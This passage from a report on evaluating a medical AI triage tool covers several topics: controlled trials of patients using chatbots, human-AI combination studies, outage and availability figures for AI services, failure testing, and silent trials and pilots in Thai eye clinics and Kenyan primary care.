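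For complex devices with several safeguards in a row, the FDA suggests a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the AI's output and what they did next. Such a study would suit the triage tool because a patient can understand the advice and still not follow it.

The draft was not yet final in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put it on the agency's second-priority list, with the human factors guidance that came out in May. The FDA has since made it a top priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In August, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess the risks of devices that use it, evaluate them before release and monitor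 them afterwards.

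## Controlled experiments that compare people with and without the system

To find out whether patients do better with or without a chatbot, researchers give it to some people and not to others, and compare how well each group does. A usability test can show why patients misunderstand the chatbot's advice, but not whether they would have done better without it.

### How the experiments work

The researchers assign people to the groups at random. If participants chose their own group, those who picked the chatbot might be younger or better at describing symptoms, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the result was due to the chatbot.

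People in the control group should be free to use whatever they would use without the system. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues on using chatbots for medical advice, most of the control group used a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. If the researchers had forbidden them to look anything up, almost any chatbot would have seemed helpful.

Keeping AI out of a control group is getting harder because search engines now show AI summaries with their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment that isolated the effect of AI by giving the control group laptops and phones that could reach the internet but blocked all known AI tools. A health service considering its own chatbot might learn more from a control group that can use ChatGPT, because many of its patients would use it anyway.

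The researchers also need an agreed right answer for each scenario. In the study by Bean and colleagues, three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

Fraser (2026) argues in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* that tests of medical AI should compare the system alone, people alone and people using the system. The score for the system alone helps show whether a poor result comes from the system or from the way people use it. But the system has to answer the same questions as the people, because the answer format can change a chatbot's score. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found this effect in the dispute over ChatGPT Health.

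### The experiment with 1,298 people

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned each to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no chatbot. Participants read one or two scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, as though they were the patient. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. The researchers collected 600 answers per group and counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on a list made by doctors.

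| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | No significant difference from people using the models |

The control group's 47% figure comes from *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a heise online news report on the study. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people with a chatbot (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The control group was also more likely to name the most serious possibilities.

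Choosing the right care matters more for safety than identifying the disease, because a patient who goes to the emergency department with the wrong disease in mind will still see a doctor. The main finding is that the chatbots neither measurably improved nor worsened this choice. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

A small benefit could have gone unnoticed. With 600 answers per group and about 43% of them correct, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is between five and six percentage points. A team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 53% needs about 390 people in each group, if each person handles one case. To detect a rise to 48%, it needs about 1,550 per group.

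The table also shows that better conversations alone would not have reliably directed patients to the right level of care. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right level in only 56.3% of cases, so a patient who left nothing out and followed the advice would still often have gone to the wrong place. The models were much better at naming conditions, and most of the failure on that task came from the conversations.

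### Where the conversations went wrong

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full scenario. At most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by roughly 25 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversations, and by at least another 30 between the conversations and the final answers.

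The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see why. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what else the model could suggest.

The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

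The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. When the researchers asked people to explain their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

These faults need different remedies. A chatbot that asks more questions could learn about symptoms the patient left out, but the patient would still have to choose from a list of possible diseases. To address that, the chatbot could put a single clear recommendation about where to go for care above the list.

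### Exam scores as a substitute

An experiment with 1,298 people is expensive, and suppliers often quote their models' scores on medical exams instead. Bean and colleagues tested whether such scores would have predicted their results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions, and compared each model's score with how well people did with that model.

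The models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well their users did. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario. This is not surprising, because exam questions already contain all the relevant facts that a patient would have to supply. The result rests on ten scenarios and three models, but a buyer would still be unwise to accept an exam score as evidence that patients will get good advice.

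### How far the results apply today

The participants were acting, as in most usability tests, and could not answer questions about symptoms the text did not mention. Real patients know more about their own symptoms but may be frightened or confused, so it is hard to tell whether they would do better or worse. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which a web search works fairly well. A chatbot might help more with rare diseases.

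The age of the models is a bigger problem. The experiment ended in October 2024, the article appeared in February 2026, and all three models are now several generations old. Newer models would probably choose the right level of care more often when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues doubt that this improvement would automatically carry over to users, because the models they tested already contained far more knowledge than people managed to get out of them.

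Newer experiments have focused on making the chatbot ask better questions, a skill doctors rely on heavily. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a chatbot to ask people about their symptoms. From June 2025 to April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app discussed their own symptoms with one of five randomly assigned versions of the chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as people usually do with a chatbot, while the other four interviewed the user. The researchers then checked whether the doctor's diagnosis that users reported was among the chatbot's top five suggestions.

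The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. Two of them asked about the standard topics that medical students learn to cover and were right in 77.5% of cases. The two that chose their own questions were right in 72.1%, not a significant difference. A team can therefore get much of the benefit by telling the chatbot to take a proper medical history.

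However, only 1,228 of the 13,917 users reported a diagnosis, and some may have misremembered it. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, and it scored the chatbot's suggestions rather than the conclusions users drew from them. *SymptomAI* therefore did not measure what happened after a correct suggestion, the step where Bean and colleagues found that people lost even more accuracy.

Users seem to accept being questioned. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 130 people to discuss a health question of their own with both Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask for more details. Participants rated the second version more helpful and better suited to their situation. This makes it less likely that patients would abandon an interview halfway, though it does not show that the participants got better advice.

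The gap has therefore probably narrowed in how patients describe their symptoms, at least for chatbots that ask good questions. It is still uncertain whether patients now make better decisions with a chatbot than with a search engine, because neither of the newer experiments compared the two.

### Doctors and medical students

People with medical training seem to benefit more than the public. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students may have done much better because they know which findings matter and can describe them in medical terms.

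The benefit is often smaller for qualified doctors, who make fewer mistakes without help. Fraser describes an experiment in which 92 doctors answered questions about five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 43% and those without it 37%, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. In another experiment, nine cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected disease of the heart muscle. They made errors in 24% of cases without a language model and 13% with one, but in 6.5% of cases the model invented something likely to matter clinically.

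An average improvement can hide cases where the system made people's answers worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer, with links to its sources, and could change their own. The share of correct answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

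The links to sources made both good and bad advice more persuasive. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Doctors gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the assistant, and in 2 of the 25 where they did not. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random. But many buyers would regard links to sources as a safeguard, so a review should test what users do when a wrong answer comes with a convincing link.

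Every doctor answered first without the assistant and then with it, and no control group answered twice without it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from reconsidering the question.

### What 106 experiments found

The assistant in the dermatology study was right 87.5% of the time on its own. Doctors who used it were right 82.6% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its every answer. This pattern is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

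They express each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse when compared with a higher standard, whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

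The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI system with an accuracy of 73% helped people with two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
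|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to distrust the AI. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. Patients who use a symptom chatbot are probably more like them than like the bird experts.

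Results also depended on the type of task. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone when people had to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as in triage. They tended to do better than either alone when people had to create something, such as a text or an image, though that gain was not statistically significant. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

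These experiments mostly predate the widespread use of chatbots, and may also have made it too hard for people to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten included experiments in which participants learned whether their answers were right. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in those experiments, particularly if the AI also explained its answers. The evidence is tentative, because none of the experiments compared participants who got feedback with participants who didn't.

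For a release review, the experiment should give participants the same feedback that real users will get. A doctor who reads the triage tool's summaries every day may find out which ones were wrong, but a patient who uses the tool twice a year will learn very little about when to trust it.

### A fact-checking experiment

Results can also change after people stop using the system. *Althea* (2026) tested AI help with fact-checking on 961 people. Some used one of two versions of a chatbot to judge whether claims were true, while others searched for evidence themselves. At a follow-up session, those who had searched for themselves judged 77.1% of claims correctly, compared with about 58% for the chatbot groups and 49.3% for a control group.

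People may learn more if they do the work themselves, but dropouts may also have skewed this result. Only 45.8% of the people who had searched for themselves came back for the follow-up, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. The less able or less interested may have dropped out, which would make the group's results look better. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, similar numbers of people left each group partway through, so dropouts are unlikely to explain its result.

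### Choosing the comparison

Which comparison a release needs depends on what would happen without the system and on who makes the final decision.

| Planned use | Main comparison |
|---|---|
| Members of the public use the system by themselves | People with the system against people using their usual means |
| A professional uses the system but has to make the decision | Professionals with the system against professionals alone |
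| The system could decide by itself, and a person would check it | The person and the system together against the system alone |
| The system would replace a person | The system alone against that person |

Vaccaro and colleagues accept comparing people who use the system with people working alone when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A hospital in that position needs its doctors to do better with the AI system than they do now, even if they don't outperform the system on its own. It should also count how often doctors change a right answer to a wrong one because of the system, since a higher average may not justify using it if the new errors are more dangerous than the old ones.

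If a person will check a system that could work alone, reviewers need to know whether the checking helps. The meta-analysis suggests that checking often doesn't help when the system is better than the person. The organisation may still want a person involved, for example so that someone is accountable, but it should count that person as a safeguard only if there is evidence that the checking reduces errors.

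Developers use the same design to test whether a model could help people do harm, in which case a large improvement is a bad result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with access to language models had an accuracy of over 17% on biology tasks with possible harmful uses, compared with about 5% for those with internet access alone.

For the NHS triage tool, the control group should do what patients do now, which is often to phone the practice and speak to a receptionist. A comparison with web searches, as in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, would be less useful, because a receptionist can ask questions and book an appointment. The main outcome should be whether patients choose the right service, with separate counts for choices that are too urgent and choices that are not urgent enough. The clinicians who read the tool's summaries need a separate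 experiment, in which some see only the patient's original words. If the tool does well with acted cases, trials in clinics can test it with people who are ill.

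## Testing whether the system is available when needed

The tests described so far all took place while the system was running, so they did not measure its availability. An accurate triage tool does not help a patient who opens it at eight on a Monday morning and gets an error message.

### The formula and what it hides

Engineers calculate availability from the mean time between failures (MTBF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR):

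availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR)

In this formula, MTBF includes only working time. A service that runs for 999 hours and then takes one hour to repair has an availability of 99.9%, which allows about 8.8 hours of outage a year. Halving the repair time improves availability as much as doubling the time between failures, and is often easier.

Availability falls when a system needs several parts at once. Suppose the triage tool needs a login service, an outside model provider and a directory of local services, and each is available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are available 99.7% of the time (0.999³), which leaves about 26 hours a year when at least one is down.

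Measured availability also depends on what counts as an outage. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) analysed the public records of eight AI services up to August 2024. ChatGPT had a new incident every 4.01 days on average and took 3.64 hours to resolve it. Counting all of that time as downtime would suggest an availability of about 96%, but the average in the study is 99.66%. The figures differ because some incidents cause no outage, the time to resolve one includes checking the repair, and OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as only 0.3 minutes. With partial outages counted in full, availability is about 99.4%. A buyer should ask how a supplier calculates its availability figure.

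An average also doesn't show when failures happen. ChatGPT had no outage on a typical day in that study, but on its worst day it was available only 77% of the time. On Monday 16 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported a problem with its chat service and developer interface from 07:32 to 08:45 British time. Those 73 minutes are only 0.014% of a year, but they include the morning rush for appointments.

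Counting requests instead of minutes gives a better measure of how an outage affects users. Suppose the triage tool gets 40% of its daily requests between eight and nine, and fails for that hour. It is available for 96% of the day, but only 60% of requests succeed. Even that 60% figure can be too high, because patients who cannot load the first page may leave no request to count.

### How often AI services fail

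Providers publish their uptime over the previous 90 days. The figures below come from Anthropic's status pages (2026), published in June and updated in August, and from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, which collected OpenAI's figures in September. An API is the interface through which other companies' products use a model.

| Service | Date in 2026 | Uptime over 90 days | Equivalent outage |
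|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 10 June | 98.82% | 25.5 hours |
| claude.ai | 26 August | 99.36% | 13.8 hours |
| Claude API | 26 August | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| ChatGPT | 4 September | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | 4 September | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |

An availability target of 99.9% allows 2.2 hours of downtime in 90 days, so only OpenAI's APIs met it. A hospital whose chatbot depended on one of the other services would have needed a backup to promise its patients 99.9% availability.

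Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of outages from January 2025 to October 2026. It includes 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours, across 17 companies that make models. Anthropic had 303 of them, averaging 2.8 hours, and OpenAI had 175, averaging 5.1 hours. Chu and colleagues also found shorter incidents for Claude than for ChatGPT in older data, with median resolution times of 0.93 and 1.32 hours. Wu's averages are longer partly because they leave out disruptions of less than an hour.

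Buyers learn little about what causes disruptions, since 95% of the status reports in Wu's registry give no cause. Where companies did name one, 27% of the disruptions came from a cloud supplier, 20% from a new release or changed settings, and 19% from too much demand. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers Microsoft's services, also found that infrastructure was the main cause.

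Spikes in user complaints about AI apps have become much more common, though much of the increase may reflect Claude's growth rather than a decline in reliability. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes an analysis of complaints to the website Downdetector about four AI apps. Days with more than ten times an app's usual number of complaints rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, but it had far fewer users at the start of the period.

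### Load tests and response times

In a load test, a script simulates many users at once. The team estimates how many conversations will be open at the same time by multiplying the number that start each minute by their average length in minutes. Suppose 4,000 patients open the triage tool between eight and nine, and each conversation lasts nine minutes. If they arrive evenly, about 600 conversations are open at once. If half of them arrive in the first ten minutes, the number reaches about 1,800. The team tests the system at both levels, then raises the load until it fails.

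The test should include logging in and uploading photos, because the model may not be the first part to fail. On 20 April 2026, a temporary fault overloaded the part of ChatGPT that checks whether users are logged in. OpenAI (2026) reported that this part had too little spare capacity and that automatic retries made the overload worse. If an app retries every failed request three times, a short fault can quadruple the load. The team should therefore keep the test running after the peak to see whether the system recovers.

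Average response times can hide long waits. If 95% of replies take two seconds and 5% take a minute, the average is only 4.9 seconds, but a patient who needs ten replies has a 40% chance of at least one minute-long wait. The team should report the time within which 95% and 99% of replies arrive, and set a limit after which the tool stops waiting and tells the patient what to do.

### Breaking parts on purpose

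Engineers also switch off one part at a time, usually in a test copy of the system, and watch what users would see. They should make parts slow as well as dead, because software often detects a slow part late. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations, which gives a team a starting list. For the triage tool, the tests might look like this:

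| What the team does | What patients might see | What they should see |
|---|---|---|
| Overloads the tool | A spinning wheel | The expected wait, emergency advice and a phone number |
| Switches off the login service | A request to log in again | A notice that the tool is down and their password is fine |
| Switches off the directory of services | A pharmacy that has closed | Advice on the type of care, with no named pharmacy |
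| Cuts the link to the model provider | No reply | Within seconds, a fixed page with emergency advice and a phone number |
| Stops summaries from reaching the clinician | "We have received your request" | A warning that the practice has not received it |

The cases in the middle column are often more dangerous than a plain refusal. A man with chest pain who reads "This service is not working. If this is an emergency, call 999" loses a few seconds, but if he sees a spinning wheel he may wait ten minutes. The case in the last row is even worse, because the patient stops looking for help.

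Misleading messages of this kind occur in practice. During the April outage, some ChatGPT users saw prompts to log in again although nothing was wrong with their accounts. On 2 June 2026, according to OpenAI, a fault in a shared part of its systems made its coding tool Codex reject requests as though users had sent too many.

Repairs can fail too, and a failure test that ends when the system first comes back would miss this. On 23 July 2026, a network supplier's maintenance error disrupted ChatGPT. After the first recovery, OpenAI reported, the supplier's automatic attack protection blocked traffic and caused a second disruption, so the incident lasted almost seven hours. Two days later, OpenAI engineers removed a faulty configuration, but an automated process put it back after about an hour and a half.

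### Losing the model provider

A product builder can prepare for the loss of its model provider by arranging a second one. Chu and colleagues supported this because they found no correlation between outages at different providers. If ChatGPT and claude.ai failed independently at their September rates, they would be down at the same time for only about 11 minutes a year.

On 3 September 2026, however, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported incidents overlapped for 78 minutes, according to the times Notebookcheck lists. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had problems the same day. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once. One such day doesn't prove a common cause, and many requests may have succeeded during the overlap. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a cause in its incident notices, and buyers usually cannot find out whether two providers depend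 on the same data centre, so the 11-minute figure is a best case.

The backup also needs its own tests. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that companies hosting the same openly available models differed in speed, how much text they accepted and how they reported errors. A backup that uses a different model may also give different advice, so the team should run the scenario tests on it before any patient depends on it. If it fails these tests, a fixed page with a phone number is safer.

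### When the system is running but worse

Monitoring software usually counts any reply as a success, even a bad one. In August 2025, a bug began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, which made the replies worse. A routine change later that month raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company deployed a fix on 4 September, almost a month after the bug appeared.

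In March and April 2026, three changes made the coding tool Claude Code worse. One contained a bug that made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

To catch such faults, a team can send cases with known answers to the live system around the clock. This works better for common faults than for rare ones. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, a team sending 100 test cases an hour has a 55% chance of reaching it in any given hour, and even then the reply might look right. Complaints from users helped Anthropic find the cause in both episodes, so a triage tool needs an easy way for patients and clinicians to report odd advice.

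### Rehearsing the manual fallback

If the triage tool fails, patients will phone the practice instead. Suppose the tool cuts calls by 30% and the practice reduces its phone staff to match. During an outage, the remaining staff would face 43% more calls than they can handle. Phone calls are a workable fallback only if the practice keeps enough people able to handle them, or can bring those people in quickly.

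A rehearsal tests how well staff cope when the tool is unavailable. One morning, the manager tells staff that the tool is down, and they work without it. An observer records how long they take to switch to the phones, how long callers wait, and whether anyone follows up with patients whose conversations were interrupted. Afterwards, staff enter their paper notes into the records, and the observer checks that none are missing. The first rehearsal should take place before launch or while the tool is still running in the background, so that no patient loses out.

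Half an hour is too short for this test. Chu and colleagues found that more than 90% of incidents ended within ten hours but 6% to 8% lasted over a day, so the plan has to work across a change of shift. Technical staff also need practice. In June 2025, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. Errors began at 11:36 p.m. in California, which was 7:36 a.m. in Britain, and full recovery took about 15 hours. OpenAI said it had lacked emergency tools for restoring the connection quickly, and planned regular recovery drills.

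People do not necessarily forget how to work without AI. Wu cites a study in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. But a receptionist who joined after the launch may never have sorted patients by phone.

### Whether every intended user can reach the system

A system can run without interruption and still be unusable for some of the people it is meant for. If one patient in a hundred relies on a screen reader (software that reads the screen aloud) and the tool does not work with it, the other 99% can still use the tool. The effects of 1% downtime would be spread across all patients, but this failure affects the same patients every time, and they may be the ones who need care most.

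Overall uptime can miss such groups. From 14 to 16 November 2026, a fault in signing in with an Apple account on Claude's iPhone app lasted 66 hours and mainly affected new users. Reviewers should therefore check access separately for each group:

- **Languages:** fluent speakers run the scenario tests in every language on offer, including dialects and the mixed language that people really type. Simulated users are a poor substitute here, as Seshadri and colleagues found.
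- **Disabilities:** testers complete the critical tasks with a screen reader, with enlarged text and with a keyboard alone. A chatbot that displays its reply word by word can make a screen reader interrupt itself or start again.
- **Old devices:** the team tries the oldest phones and browsers that it says it supports, including the camera.
- **Weak connections:** engineers slow the network down and interrupt it, because poor internet can stop a working system, as it did in some Thai clinics. A four-megabyte photo takes 64 seconds to upload at half a megabit per second. If the tool gives up after 30 seconds, that patient can never send one.

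Automated checks against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, find some of these barriers with little effort, but they cannot replace tests with disabled users. In *Guidelines Are Only Half of the Story* (2012), Power, Freire and colleagues asked 32 blind people to carry out tasks on 16 websites and recorded 1,383 problem instances. The guidelines then in force covered only 50.4% of these, so a website could meet every guideline and still cause these users problems. The percentage may be different today, because the guidelines have since changed and the study did not include chatbots.

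A user study of the triage tool could follow the same method. Patients would use their own phones, connections and assistive software, and the researchers would record how many in each group finished the critical tasks without help. If a group cannot finish them, the practice needs to keep its phone line open to that group every day and ensure that they wait no longer for care than patients who use the app.

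## Silent trials, pilots and staged releases

A system can pass every test described so far and still fail in a working clinic, where staff are busy and patients are really ill. To check for this while limiting harm, a team can start with a silent trial, in which staff don't see the system's output, then let a small group use it in their work during a pilot, and then widen access in a staged release.

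### Silent trials

The team connects the system to live data, records its output for each case, and later compares the output with what happened to the patient or with an expert's judgement. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) says this can show how accurate the system is locally, whether it does worse for some groups of patients, and how many alerts it would produce.

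*The silent trial* describes a model that looks for blocked kidneys in infants. The researchers measured its accuracy as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen ill child a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. This fell from 0.90 on earlier cases to 0.50 on live ones, which is no better than chance. The live cases differed in the children's ages, which kidney was blocked and the image format. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases. A test on stored images would not have revealed the new format, and no child received worse care because of the fault.

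A review led by Adelaide University researchers found no formal guidelines for how hospitals should run such trials, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The trials varied greatly in their methods and measures. Some reported measures of little clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. The researchers are now developing guidelines.

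### A silent trial of chest X-rays

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial used to decide how to set up an AI system that looks for 124 kinds of abnormality. Each hospital has to choose which of these should move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist. If it chooses too few, some X-rays showing cancer stay in the ordinary queue, and if it chooses too many, the priority queue becomes just as slow.

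In June and July 2024, the system ran silently on 13,802 X-rays that GPs had requested in Greater Manchester. Two months was too short to learn which patients had cancer. The researchers therefore measured how many cancers the system flagged on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer, and assumed that 1% of the live X-rays showed a cancer. They compared three settings:

| Abnormalities that give an X-ray priority | Share of known cancers flagged | Share of live X-rays flagged |
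|---|---|---|
| The 18 most strongly linked to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 chosen by clinicians | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| All 41 of possible importance | 97.3% | 37.9% |

Increasing the number of abnormalities from 18 to 32 would catch about seven more cancers among the live X-rays and add about 1,500 X-rays to the priority queue. A further increase to 41 would catch only about two more cancers and add over 2,200 more X-rays to the queue. The clinicians chose the middle setting of 32, and the results went into the safety case that English hospitals prepare under DCB0160.

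The study also estimates that 99.95% of X-rays without a flag would show no lung cancer, but a system that never flagged anything would already score 99%. The researchers left out cancers that the original radiologist had not noticed, so the study does not show whether the AI would catch what doctors miss. They also used the same data to choose the settings and to score them, and at least one of them was affiliated with the AI's maker. The percentages may therefore be lower at another hospital.

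A silent trial cannot show whether some patients get a diagnosis sooner or how much longer others wait, because it does not change the order of the queue. It also suits some systems better than others. The NHS triage tool could run silently on the written requests patients already send to their practice, but it could not ask its follow-up questions without patients noticing.

### The pilot in Thai eye clinics

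The best-known pilot to reveal what accuracy tests had missed involved a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested such a system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All the images were clear enough to assess, and the system was about as accurate as a specialist.

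For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used an AI system to assess photographs of patients' eyes. Before the system arrived, nurses took the photographs and emailed the normal-looking ones to a specialist in batches covering several weeks. The results usually took another one to two weeks. The AI system could give a result while the patient was still at the clinic.

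However, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images for low quality, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet at several clinics also delayed the uploads the system required. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, though people had been waiting since six in the morning.

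The 2019 test contained only gradable images, so it could not have revealed the problem with rejected ones. The researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records, and patients no longer got an automatic referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This avoided some unnecessary journeys without lowering the quality threshold.

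*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on a larger study of the system's accuracy, which covered 7,651 patients in Thailand from December 2018 to March 2020. A specialist checked every image as a safeguard. The system correctly judged whether patients had sight-threatening disease in 94.7% of cases, compared with 93.5% for the specialists. It also found more of the cases that threatened sight (91.4% against 84.8%). A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, noted that important questions remained open, including whether the system would bring its expected benefits, such as more patients following up a referral if they hear about it on the spot. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* says that its retinal screening tool has since screened over 200,000 patients around the world. That shows the system can work outside a few chosen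 clinics, but not how many people have kept their sight because of it.

### An AI aid for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI aid on far more patients. Clinical officers, who train for three years plus a supervised internship, provide most of its care. The language model GPT-4o checks their notes in the background as they type. A green mark means no concerns, yellow means moderate concerns that the clinician can choose to read, and red opens a warning that they must acknowledge. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

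*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. The tool ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. The study covered almost 40,000 visits. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits.

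With the tool, clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Based on the study's figures, the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. These rates are rough because doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The tool also led clinicians to write longer notes, so some care may have looked better because the notes described it more fully. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

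The pilot also exposed a fault that earlier testing had missed. When many clinicians used the tool at once, it became so slow that its advice came too late. Penda rewrote the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

During the first month, 35% to 40% of visits with clinicians who had the tool ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as in the group that could not see the warnings. From March, Penda supported staff more actively. Experienced colleagues coached them, managers discussed cases in which the tool had helped, and each clinician learned how often they left warnings unresolved compared with others. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

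The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards. Active support probably matters, as Korom and colleagues conclude from this, but Penda had also made the tool faster and improved its warnings, and the clinicians had gained more practice. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap (−3.0% to 11.1% and 6.8% to 18.3%). An organisation that installs a similar tool without the support should not expect the larger reduction.

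### Whether the Kenyan patients did better

Fewer errors in the notes may not make patients healthier. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered the calls.

A randomised trial then measured patients' health directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

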